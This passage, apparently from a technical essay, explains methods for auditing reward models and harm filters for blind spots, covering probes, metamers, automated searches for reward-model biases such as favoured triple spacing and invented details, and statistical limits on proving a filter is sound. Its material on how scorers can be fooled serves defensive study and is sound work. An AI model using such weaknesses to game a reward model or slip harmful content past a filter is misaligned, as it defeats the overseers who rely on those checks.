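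This result comes from one model and one task, and the components only approximate the activations. But *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the pattern, in both directions, in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, although those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the activations for the same parts did affect the answer, but the probe could barely decode the count from them.

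Reading contributions from a reward model's weights has a similar weakness. Since the final layer is a weighted sum, an analyst can split the score into the amount each component contributes. Nadaf compared these amounts with the effect of replacing each component's activations with those from a worse response. The two rankings would agree if contributions reflected importance, but their average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In Skywork, the last layers contributed most to the score on a helpfulness example, but replacing activations in the first layers had the largest effect. Nadaf tested only one pair of responses for each of three categories, so the exact figures mean little, but they don't support treating a component's large contribution as proof that the model uses it.

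An auditor can test directly whether the score uses the dose by changing only the dose and recording both the probe's reading and the score. If the reading changes sharply but the score does not, the dose reached the activations and the final layer discarded it. If neither changes, the auditor has learned little about the activations, because a different probe might have found the dose there.

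## Searching for blind spots that nobody has named

An auditor has to think of doses before editing them or probing for them. To find a blind spot that nobody has named, the auditor has to search for a pair of texts that get nearly the same score T but very different ratings from a trusted judge, such as a pharmacist, a panel of reviewers or a stronger AI model.

The two texts should also be as similar as possible. If a filter gives 2.3 to both a harmless poem and a prescription for a fatal overdose, at least one of the scores is wrong, but the pair doesn't show which feature the filter missed. If the filter outputs only a flag, dissimilar pairs are also too easy to find, since any harmful answer that passes can be paired with any harmless one that passes.

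### The commoner search is for wrong rewards

Most published searches look for the opposite fault, where a feature changes the score but shouldn't. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used explanations of a reward model's preferences on 50 pairs of responses to identify six candidate faults, including high scores for redundant elaboration and polished language. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) measured biases in five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that even reward models with high benchmark accuracy are oversensitive, because they give different scores to equally good responses.

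Wrong rewards are easier to notice than blind spots. Someone who reads the highest-scoring responses will soon see that many are too long, but has no reason to notice that two responses in the middle of the list have the same score.

A reward model can score equally good responses differently and also give too little weight to a dangerous difference, and fixing one fault can worsen the other. For example, treating nearby scores as equal would stop the model from ranking equally good responses, but it would also hide a dangerous dose that raises a harm score only from 0.2 to 0.3.

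### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Much of the early work on this kind of blindness concerns images. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers without losing any information, then uses some of the numbers to classify the image and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the used numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the classifier backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

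The classifier's error rate was close to those of standard networks, and a different search method found the same failure in an ordinary one. Jacobsen and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance. The numbers the classifier ignores can hold information about the correct label that the numbers it uses lack, because ordinary training with log loss directly increases only the information in the numbers it uses. Once a few features predict the labels well, training does little to make the network use the others. In one test, a network learned to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lay on. It reached 100% accuracy, yet a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

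Preference data can contain similar shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding features that predict a data set's labels, without needing a list of candidate features in advance. In the safety section of the benchmark RewardBench 2, it found that apologetic refusals predicted the label with 100% precision. A reward model trained on pairs like these could do well by detecting apologies, and might never learn what makes an answer dangerous.

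### Ignoring too much or reacting to too much

Developers can make a model less sensitive by training it to ignore small changes to its input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show how this can create blindness. Their argument concerns images, but it also works for text. Suppose the developers measure a change by the number of characters it affects:

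- Original: "Take 500 mg every six hours."
- Overdose: "Take 5000 mg every six hours."
- Paraphrase: "Swallow half a gram four times a day."

The overdose adds one character, while the harmless paraphrase changes nearly all of them and keeps the dose the same. Because the dangerous change is the smaller one, developers can't fix the filter by training it to ignore changes up to a certain number of characters. A filter that ignores one-character changes will miss the overdose, and one that ignores only smaller changes can still react to the paraphrase.

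A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. If a distance always placed texts with the same label closer together than texts with different labels, anyone could label a new text by copying the label of its nearest labeled example. The argument applies only to training that uses such a distance, and a model that always matched the judge would have neither fault.

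Tramèr and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to make people see a different digit, then asked 40 people to label the results. One model they tested had been proven to stay at least 87% accurate under any change up to a certain size. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time.

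The proof was mathematically correct, but it rested on the assumption that the original label stayed right after every change. Ordinary models did better on these images than models trained to resist small changes. Adding rotated and shifted digits to training helped the resistant models, but they still did worse than an ordinary one. A text auditor could make the same mistake as the proof by editing an answer and keeping its old harm label.

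### Are these failures specific to one model?

A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as another input at a chosen layer of a model, although the two may look completely different. Researchers usually make one by starting from noise and adjusting it until the activations match.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many ways such a search can change an input without changing the model's activations. If an input consists of d adjustable numbers and the activations respond to r independent directions of change, the other d − r directions leave the activations unchanged, at least for very small changes. A single score responds to at most one direction, so at least d − 1 directions leave it unchanged. Most of these directions are probably harmless, and text can't change in tiny steps, so the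 formula is only a rough guide for reward models.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Feather and colleagues tested more than a dozen image networks. People could recognize some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise. How well people recognized a model's metamers closely tracked how well other models recognized them, which suggests that each model ignores some things that other models don't.

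If so, an image that matches the activations of several networks at once should be easier to recognize. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* that this was true for groups of convolutional networks, a long-established design for image models. Matching several networks worked less well for transformers, the design behind most language models. Some of the transformers' metamers looked natural, but other models often failed to recognize them.

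Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, measured how much of the problem is specific to one model. They took four image classifiers trained to resist small changes and searched for images that two of them confidently labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 such images.

| Whose choices | Agreement with individual people |
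|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images aimed at them | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images aimed at the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the images | 67.3% on average |
| Other people, on all the images | 81.3% on average |

Guessing would give 50%. The classifiers did much worse on images aimed at them, so many of the failures were specific to one model. But even classifiers that played no part in the search agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other, so some of the failures were shared. An auditor who tests one filter only on failures found in another will therefore probably underestimate the first filter's faults.

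Disagreement between filters is attractive for text audits because an auditor can search for it without a judge. The auditor could look for edits that sharply change one filter's score but barely change another's, then ask a pharmacist about only the best examples. The pharmacist is still needed because the filter whose score changes may be oversensitive.

### Letting a language model propose the features

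A pair of matching inputs doesn't come with an explanation of what the model missed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for features described in plain English, using only the reward model's scores. For a feature A, a language model rewrites responses to create pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in A. They then calculate two quantities:

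- R(A) is the average score of the versions with the feature minus the average score of those without it.
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature. Ties count as half.

The feature is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model favours it and the judge doesn't. The search works like this for each of 20 topics:

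1. Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model compares answers to the same prompt and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, because it might then just list those it had read about. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidates.
3. The program estimates R(A) and J(A) on a small batch of prompts. It keeps the candidates with the best trade-offs between the two, meaning that few or no others beat them on both.
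4. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the program tests these together with the survivors. After five rounds of testing, which cover 320 features in total, ten remain.
5. The program tests the finalists on new prompts, with rewrites by three different language models.

With so many candidates, some will look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested at that stage. They then removed near-duplicates and features that people wouldn't find undesirable, which left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

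The final test used another set of unseen prompts and required evidence from at least two of the three rewriting models, in case one of them had made an unintended change. The combined p-value is twice the second-smallest of the three. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4 combine to 0.0004. Multiplying by 17, the number of candidates, gives 0.0068, which is below the threshold of 0.01. Ten of the candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

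The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The strangest finding was that it often gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between words. The search reached this feature indirectly:

| Round | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
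| 3 | Three spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model correctly penalized typing errors, so a search that stopped at the first proposals would have missed the spacing. Wang and colleagues also compared their five-round search with a three-round search and a single large round, each testing 320 features. The five-round search did best, but they ran each version only once.

Another candidate was a made-up quotation from an official, so they tested invented details more broadly by hand. When users asked about events that never happened, adding such details to the answer raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers with them only 16% of the time.

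People could disagree about whether some of the 17 candidates are faults. One is a suggestion that users distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, a response some developers might want.

To check whether the search misses important biases, Wang and colleagues planted some in a reward model. They chose three features that a program can detect: openings such as "Sure", section headers and lists. For each feature, they created two versions of the model, one with a bonus for the feature and one with a penalty, and added random noise to both. The proposal step could find the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, but it struggled when the feature was very rare or very common in the sampled answers. Each condition had only ten trials, and the test shows little about subtler features because all three are easy to see.

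### Changing the objectives to look for blindness

One of the 20 topics was medical advice, and it produced no candidates. That is no evidence that the reward model responds to doses. If it ignored them, R(A) would be zero for a dangerous dose, and the search would reject the feature for failing to raise the score. To look for blindness, an auditor would have to change most of the steps:

| | Search for wrong rewards | Search for blindness |
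|---|---|---|
| Source of proposals | Answers with high and low scores | Answers with similar scores but different harm labels |
| Requirement for the score | Rises on average | Hardly changes in any pair |
| Requirement for the judge | Prefers the version without the feature | Gives the two versions different harm labels |
| Final test | Rules out an average change of zero or less | Rules out changes larger than a margin |

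The second row should use the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, because large rises and falls could cancel out in R(A). The judge should label each version separately because a preference doesn't show how much the difference matters. A judge might always prefer the tidier of two harmless answers, but a harm filter doesn't need to distinguish them.

The judge's requirement also rules out edits that change nothing, since they would leave both the score and the harm label the same.

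Showing that a score doesn't change takes more data than showing that it does. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 1, a batch of 32 pairs gives a 90% interval of about ±0.30 around the average, which is too wide to establish equivalence at a margin of 0.2. Small batches can still help to choose candidates. For the final test, correcting for 17 candidates raises the number of pairs needed per candidate from 215 to about 410, assuming the true average is zero. The auditor still has to check individual pairs.

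Generating the proposals is harder. Ordinary language models rarely recommend lethal doses, so the sampled answers may not contain any. The auditor could add answers from incident reports, or ask a language model what a pharmacist would check. The search would still miss any feature that both the judge and the reward model ignore.

### Scoring every possible token

An auditor can test very short responses exhaustively, so nobody has to propose which ones to try. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reward model's vocabulary is small enough to test every token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That took about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000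 for one based on Gemma.

The result is a complete ranking of tokens, so an auditor can look for ones that score nearly the same but should be far apart. In a 2-billion-parameter model's ranking, "pathologist" scored −9.25 and "massacres" −9.31, while "love" scored above 4. Christian and colleagues found that reward models generally distinguish less sharply among low-scoring tokens than among high-scoring ones. If this also holds for full answers, a reward model may be poor at telling a bad answer from a catastrophic one.

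The ten models' rankings differed considerably, even between models from the same developer. Many also gave higher scores to more common tokens, and some gave very low scores to words for certain identity groups.

Scoring every possible response is practical only for one-token responses, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token responses. A single token also can't reveal blindness to a dangerous dose, because the danger depends on the drug and the patient. But an auditor could keep the rest of an answer the same and vary only the dose. Testing every whole-milligram dose from 1 to 10,000 mg would take 10,000 scores and show at which dose, if any, the filter starts to react.

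### Features that the teaching data left out

An auditor with access to the training data can look for likely blind spots without running the model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this for robots that learn from human demonstrations. For example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee and concentrates on keeping it upright. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time, so the robot may learn that the distance doesn't matter.

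In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i in the demonstration, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. If this product is close to zero, we can't tell from the data whether the person didn't care or wasn't paying attention.

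One method flags features that vary more across a person's demonstrations to a robot than they would if the person had been controlling them. It uses simulations to estimate the normal amount of variation and a language model to remove irrelevant features. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, this improved the learned reward function by an average of 0.021 on a normalized scale. Asking for more demonstrations without naming the feature made it worse by 0.018.

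Reward models usually learn from comparisons, where a different pattern reveals the gap. An auditor can label a candidate feature in both responses of every pair and see which case applies:

| Pattern in the pairs | What the data teach about the feature |
|---|---|
| Both responses always have the same value | Nothing |
| The values differ, but always along with another feature | Its effect can't be separated from the other feature's |
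| The values differ independently, but choices don't depend on them | Annotators were indifferent or didn't notice |
| The values differ independently, and choices depend on them | How much it matters |

Only new questions can settle the third case. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, the robot offers a person two options that differ in the neglected feature and tells them to focus on it. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, choosing them this way improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method. For the medical data, annotators could compare answers that differ only in dose, with an instruction to check the dose.

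A gap in the data makes a blind spot possible but not certain, and a model can also fail to learn from good data. The method also needs a list of candidate features, so it finds neglected features only if a person or a language model has put them on the list.

### Choosing a search

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers | The model's weights and activations | Many adjustments for each example | Features that are hard to recognize in unnatural inputs |
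| Disagreement between models | Scores from two models | Many scores, then human judgments | Blind spots that both models share |
| Language-model proposals | Scores | Calls to the AI judge | Features absent from the proposals, or that the judge also ignores |
| Every token | Scores | One score per token | Anything that depends on several words |
| Gaps in training data | The training data | Labelling features in every example | Features not on the list, and failures to learn from good data |

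A search can take considerable computation even when each score takes little. Reznik and colleagues made 2,688 main search runs, each testing up to 11,000 images, or about 30 million at most. Wang and colleagues studied only one family of reward models because of the cost of the AI judge. Most of these searches are also much harder for an outside auditor who can get only flags, not scores, because a flag doesn't show whether a change has moved the score closer to the threshold.

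Language-model proposals with the revised objectives seem the most promising option for a reward model or filter that reads text, because they produce descriptions that people can check. If the training data are available, looking for gaps in them first would give the search better candidates. Metamers have taught researchers a lot about image models, but a pharmacist could do little with a meaningless string of words that produces the right activations.

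Whichever method the auditor uses, a striking pair can suggest a blind spot but can't prove one. Suppose a dangerous dose raises a filter's score by 1 point on average, and the changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The score will move by less than 0.2 points in about 10% of pairs. A search through thousands of pairs will find many of these and make the filter look blind to doses. The auditor therefore has to name the feature the pair suggests and test it with controlled edits to texts the search didn't use.

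## What an audit cannot establish from data

An auditor may test the medical filter, measure the information it lacks, search for unnamed features, and find nothing wrong. The value of that result depends on which problems the tests could have detected.

The challenger is a second model that tries to predict harm better than the filter does. If it reads unflagged answers that it was not trained on, and predicts which are harmful much better than their overall harm rate would, the text must contain information about harm that the flag lacks, however the challenger works. But if it does no better than the overall rate, the auditor has learned only that this kind of model, trained on these examples, found no such information.

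### Information that ordinary probes miss

An extreme example shows how much a probe can miss. Suppose each text records 40 yes-or-no facts, each decided by a fair coin toss, and the text is harmful if the number of yeses is odd. The text determines the label S, so it holds 1 bit about S. If a filter gives every text the same score, the score carries none of that bit.

Yet any 39 of the 40 facts are useless for predicting the label, because the last one can still make the count of yeses odd or even. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the facts, can do no better than predict 50% each time, and neither can a decision tree that checks up to 39 facts. Memorizing examples doesn't help, because there are about a trillion combinations of facts and a sample of 10,000 texts will almost certainly never repeat one. An auditor using any of these methods would find no missing information. An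 auditor who thought of counting the yeses could confirm the rule with 20 texts, since random labels would match it on all 20 only about once in a million tries.

Harm rarely works like parity (whether a count is odd or even), where no single input predicts the answer. A dangerous dose, for example, usually predicts some harm on its own, so a simple probe can detect a signal. Requests written in a cipher are closer to parity, because a small model may be unable to decode them. A clean result should therefore always name the kind of model that found nothing.

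Ordinary data also cannot show that a text fails to determine whether it is harmful. When no text appears twice, some rule always fits the labels perfectly, even if it is only a list of every text with its label. So if the best challenger's log loss stops falling at 0.2 bits, that does not prove the remaining 0.2 bits are irreducible. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) includes a related result as an exercise. Suppose a test of "the label is a function of the input" has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution. Then it rejects that claim at most 5% of the time for any distribution whose inputs never repeat, even if the labels are pure chance. Labelling the same text twice avoids this problem, but the two labels may also differ because a labeller made a mistake.

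One useful guarantee needs no challenger. The missing information can't exceed the uncertainty about harm that remains once the score is known:

I(S; X | T) ≤ H(S | T) ≤ expected log loss of the recalibrated score

If a recalibrated score predicts harm on fresh answers with a log loss of 0.05 bits, then it misses at most about 0.05 bits of information about harm, however hard that information is to extract from the text. This ceiling is 0.5 bits for the tone filter, which is also the exact amount missing, and 1 bit in the parity example. The ceiling means little without the harm rate, because if 1% of answers are harmful, even a filter that never flags anything has a ceiling of 0.08 bits.

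### Why a continuous score is harder to test than a flag

A challenger's success is less conclusive when the filter outputs a continuous score, because the auditor then has to show that the dose predicts harm among answers with the same score, and hardly any answers share one.

The first condition for a blind spot, T ⊥⊥ V, doesn't have this problem. The auditor can shuffle the dose labels among the answers many times and check whether the real difference in scores is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. If score and dose are independent, the real arrangement is as likely as any shuffled one, so a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution.

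Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that nothing comparable exists for S ⊥⊥ V | T when T is continuous. Suppose a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the dose adds nothing once the score is known. Then it also raises an alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the dose does add something, so it does no better than raising alarms at random 5% of the time. A larger sample doesn't help, and neither does restricting the scores to a fixed range. The result still holds when the label and the feature are both yes-or-no, since the proof needs only the conditioning variable to be continuous.

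A score can contain information about the dose in digits that nobody reads. Suppose dangerous doses make harm more likely among answers with the same score. Someone then overwrites the thirtieth decimal place of every score with 1 if the dose is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. The dose can be read from the new score, so once that score is known, the dose adds no further information about harm. But the old and new scores agree to 29 decimal places, so a test that correctly raises an alarm for the old scores will also raise a false one for the new scores. To guarantee few false alarms, the test must raise few alarms for either set of scores, including the old ones, where an alarm would be correct. Checking the thirtieth decimal place wouldn't help, because the same change could be made at the fortieth.

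Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter proof, which they credit to Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*:

1. Draw a list of a billion answers from the distribution, all with different scores. Within the list, the score identifies the answer and so settles both dose and harm. The dose adds nothing.
2. A test with a guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate must therefore raise an alarm for at most 5% of the samples that come from the list.
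3. A sample of 1,000 answers from the list looks exactly like a sample from the original distribution unless some answer comes up twice, which happens at most 0.05% of the time.
4. So the test raises an alarm for at most 5.05% of samples from the original distribution, even if the dose matters enormously there. Lengthening the list brings the figure as close to 5% as anyone likes.

This version needs the guarantee to cover finite lists, which Shah and Peters don't require, but it still works when V is the whole text. Sutherland notes that the theorem about continuous distributions doesn't apply directly to that case because the score is computed from the text.

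The list also exposes a weakness in the definition of sufficiency. A filter could score text only on tone but encode a unique fingerprint of the text in the score's last decimal places. The score would be formally sufficient, because someone with a complete table of fingerprints could look up the text, but no operator could use that information. For most audits, it is sensible to round the score to the precision that decisions depend on and make claims about the rounded score.

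Rounding helps because, as Kim and colleagues show, the difficulty comes from scores that rarely repeat, whether or not they are strictly continuous. If a score has a finite number of possible values, a test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the probability that two answers in the sample share a score. For 1,000 answers and a billion equally likely scores, that is 0.05 percentage points. With 128 possible scores, each would have about eight answers, and the limit would no longer restrict the test's power. Some reward models' scores may already be this coarse, because bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, has only 128 values from 2 up to 4.

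### Weaker promises and everyday failures

Most tests in practical use have a weaker guarantee. For each distribution, their false-alarm rate eventually settles at 5% or below as the sample grows, but no sample size is large enough for every distribution. In September 2026, Sutherland proved that no test with this guarantee can eventually detect every dependence. For any such test, there is some dependent distribution for which its power eventually stays below 5.1%, or any other figure above 5%. Two earlier papers had claimed that such a test could detect any dependence eventually, but their proofs were flawed.

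This is a milder limit than Shah and Peters's, because a test with the weaker promise can do better than chance against every dependence. Sutherland constructs one using a measure of dependence Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, and a threshold δ that the auditor chooses. As the sample grows, the probability of an alarm approaches

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ)

With α at 5%, the test eventually detects any dependence at or above the threshold. It raises an alarm 52.5% of the time for a dependence half the size of the threshold, and 14.5% of the time for one a tenth the size of the threshold. Lowering the threshold towards zero as data arrive would eventually detect every dependence, but for some distributions without any dependence, the false-alarm rate would keep returning to nearly 100%. An auditor cannot use these results to work out how many answers are enough, so I would not count them as support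 for a conclusion drawn from 1,000 answers.

Real tests often go wrong because of ordinary prediction errors, according to *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025). The theorems don't explain these failures, since auditors are unlikely to meet a filter that hides doses in the thirtieth decimal place. A common kind of test fits one curve that predicts harm from the score and another that predicts the dose from the score, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure works this way.

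Suppose that 60% of answers with scores near 2 are harmful and 60% have dangerous doses, independently of each other, but both curves predict 50%. Each prediction is then too low by 0.1 on average, and the product of the two errors averages 0.01 instead of zero. With 100 such answers, that difference is too small to distinguish from random variation, but with 10,000 it is four standard errors from zero, and the test will almost certainly raise a false alarm. Shah and Peters show that their test is reliable if, among other conditions, the product of the two curves' mean squared errors is much smaller than 1 divided by the sample size. Here each curve is off by 0.1, so the product is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1/10,000, which is too large for a sample of 10,000.

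In two simulations, He and colleagues found false-alarm rates of 21% and 10%, against the usual target of 5%. The 21% rate came from the simulation in which the same parts of the conditioning variable drove both the predictions and the dependence being tested. Fitting the curves on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because a curve can be wrong in the same places on any sample.

These tests can also miss real dependence. If dangerous doses are associated with harm at low scores and with harmlessness at high scores, the products can average to zero overall. He et al. show that a test tuned to narrower ranges of the conditioning variable can find such patterns, but the tuning can also pick out places where the curves are wrong and so raise more false alarms.

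### Tests that an auditor can rely on

An exact test exists for a flag. The auditor separates the flagged answers from the others and shuffles the dose labels only within each group. Suppose the tone filter passes eight answers, and only the four with dangerous doses are harmful. Suppose also that the flagged answers are all harmful, so shuffling their dose labels doesn't affect the result. There are 70 ways to assign four "dangerous" labels to the eight passed answers, and only one matches the harm labels perfectly, so the p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%.

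The same method works for the whole text. The auditor shuffles the harm labels within each group, retrains the challenger on the shuffled labels many times, and checks whether the challenger trained on the real labels beats nearly all of the retrained ones. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any challenger, but the test's power still depends on choosing one that can find the information, and a linear probe would miss a parity here too.

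For a continuous score, the auditor can divide the scores into bands and shuffle within each band. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, point out that this tests "a different hypothesis", which here is that the dose adds no information about harm once the band is known. Suppose half the answers in a band have a 40% risk of harm, half have a 60% risk, and the score equals the risk. Dangerous doses appear in 40% of the first half and 60% of the second, and are unrelated to harm within each half. Across the whole band, 52% of the answers with dangerous doses are harmful, compared with 48% of the others, so the dose helps predict harm when only the band is known, even though it adds nothing once the exact score is known.

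The test would seldom detect the difference with 400 answers in that band, but it nearly always would with 10,000. More data therefore makes a false alarm about the exact score more likely. Kim and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate can approach 100% when the bands are too wide.

Narrow bands limit the damage if the mix of doses changes smoothly with the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate by

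α + L × h × √(2n)

Here n is the number of answers, h is the width of the widest band, and L is the fastest rate at which the distribution of doses changes per point of score, measured by the Hellinger distance (a relative of total variation). If L is 1 and n is 1,000, keeping the added error below 5 percentage points requires bands about 0.001 points wide. Scores spread over 10 points would need about 9,000 bands for 1,000 answers, so most bands would be empty. This bound is a worst case. Kim and colleagues' results allow wider bands when harm also changes smoothly with the score, but the auditor has to assume the smoothness in either case.

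Chen and colleagues study a neater version, in which the auditor sorts the answers by score and pairs each with its neighbour. Suppose that in 60 of the pairs, one answer is harmful and the other harmless, and one gives a dangerous dose and the other a safe one. If the dose carried no information about harm beyond the score, the dangerous dose would be in the harmful answer about half the time. If it is in the harmful answer in 45 of the 60 pairs, chance would produce a count at least that high about once in 15,000 audits. Chen and colleagues show that using pairs reduces power by at most a constant factor when the distributions are smooth.

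Randomized edits remove the need to assume smoothness. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin for each answer and inserts a dangerous dose for heads or a safe one for tails, regardless of the rest of the answer. A pharmacist then labels the edited answers. If the score is ancillary for the dose, as the first condition for a blind spot requires, the dose is dangerous with probability 1/2 at every exact score.

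The auditor can now simulate 999 more sets of coin tosses and measure how closely each set matches the harm labels among answers with similar scores. If the dose added no information about harm once the score was known, the real tosses would be no different from the simulated ones, and would match the labels most closely of all 1,000 sets in only about one audit in 1,000. Shah and Peters note, as does Sutherland, that conditional independence becomes testable when the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable is known.

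This is probably the best test available for a named feature, but the coin flip breaks any link between dose and tone, so the result describes the edited answers and not the mix of answers that patients see. The test also works only for features that a program can set without spoiling the text.

### How much of the text survives

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows that no practical number of samples can guarantee that a reward model keeps most of the information in a long text. If a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and is right at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then for N of at least 50 the bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of cases. With 10,000 samples, that is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. A related limit of ln N, about 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples, applies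 if the developer knows the joint distribution exactly but has only samples of each variable on its own.

The argument for the first limit resembles the billion-answer list example. If 10,000 texts are all different, they might come from an unlimited supply or from a fixed collection of 7 billion, because 10,000 texts drawn from that collection would include a repeat less than 1% of the time. A text from the collection carries at most 22.7 nats of information, which is enough to identify it among the 7 billion. A method that used the sample to guarantee more than 22.7 nats would be wrong if the texts came from the collection.

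Suppose a developer claims that a model's final activations retain 2,000 bits of information about a thousand-word answer. The developer would need about 10³⁰⁰ samples to guarantee this without making assumptions about the distribution. McAllester and Stratos offer an estimator that can produce values this large, but those values are not guaranteed to be lower or upper bounds on the true amount. They also found an error in a published proof of a stronger guarantee for MINE, a neural-network estimator of mutual information.

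This limit does not affect an audit of a yes-or-no safety variable. A text can hold at most 1 bit (0.69 nats) of information about whether it is harmful, and the limit is already 12.8 nats with 50 samples. An auditor should therefore measure how much information about harm a score keeps, rather than how much information about the whole text.

### Rare inputs, unlisted features and changing use

An audit can miss rare failures simply because its sample is too small. If a filter fails on one answer in 100,000, a service that produces 10 million answers a day will have about 100 failures daily. A random sample of 10,000 answers would have a 90% chance of containing no failures. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 answers without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Even that result would be weak evidence of how the filter performs against people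 who are trying to get past it, because they don't choose their inputs at random.

Passing tests for 20 features doesn't show that a filter can handle a twenty-first, or combinations of the 20. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a filter can respond properly to each feature alone but fail when two occur together. Reviewers can't be relied on to spot what the list of tested features leaves out. Two AI judges, for example, approved a flawed benchmark of leaked personal details.

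Finally, the texts may change after the audit. If the total variation distance between the audit distribution and the texts in use is 0.1, a failure rate of 1% in the audit could rise to as much as 11% in use. The auditor can't prove that this distance is small, because a classifier may fail to tell the two sets of texts apart even when the distance is large.

### Wording a clean result

"The filter has no blind spots" is a claim that no audit can support. These are some narrower claims that are also easy to overstate:

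| Tempting claim | What the data can support |
|---|---|
| The score responds to dangerous doses | The score rose by the required amount in a stated share of edits to a stated kind of answer |
| The score ignores dialect | Changes larger than the margin are rarer than a stated rate, for the dialects and texts in the test |
| The score contains all the safety information | A named challenger found no more than a stated amount missing, and the ceiling is a stated number of bits |
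| The text doesn't settle whether the answer is harmful | No model in the test could predict harm any better from the text |

A clean result is more convincing if the same audit has caught a deliberately planted fault. For example, the auditor can run a copy of the filter on inputs with the doses deleted, then run the challenger on the copy's scores. If the challenger doesn't detect that anything is missing, a clean result on the original is very weak evidence that the filter has no blind spots.

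For the medical filter, a careful report with invented figures might read:

> Version 3 of the filter reads the patient's question and the answer. The audit used English answers from October 2026, which two pharmacists labelled for harm. In 300 answers, a program raised a safe dose tenfold, and the harm score rose by at least 1 point every time. With 95% confidence, the score would rise this much for about 99% or more of such edits to similar answers. On 10,000 other answers, the recalibrated score predicted harm with a log loss of 0.20 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for a forecast that ignored the score. An 8-billion-parameter language model that read the text as well as the score lowered the loss by 0.01 bits (95% interval, 0.00 to 0.02). For a copy of the filter that could not read doses, the same model lowered the loss by 0.15 bits. The original score may still lack up to about 0.20 bits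 of information about harm that this model cannot detect. The audit did not test other named features, other languages, later versions of the filter or deliberate attempts to evade it.

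## What a blind spot does in training, and how repairs go wrong

An audit tests a score on existing texts. If developers then use the score to train a chatbot, the chatbot starts to write different texts. When the score is blind to a feature, training doesn't push the chatbot to improve it, and can make it worse if the feature competes with something the score rewards.

### Errors that training leaves alone

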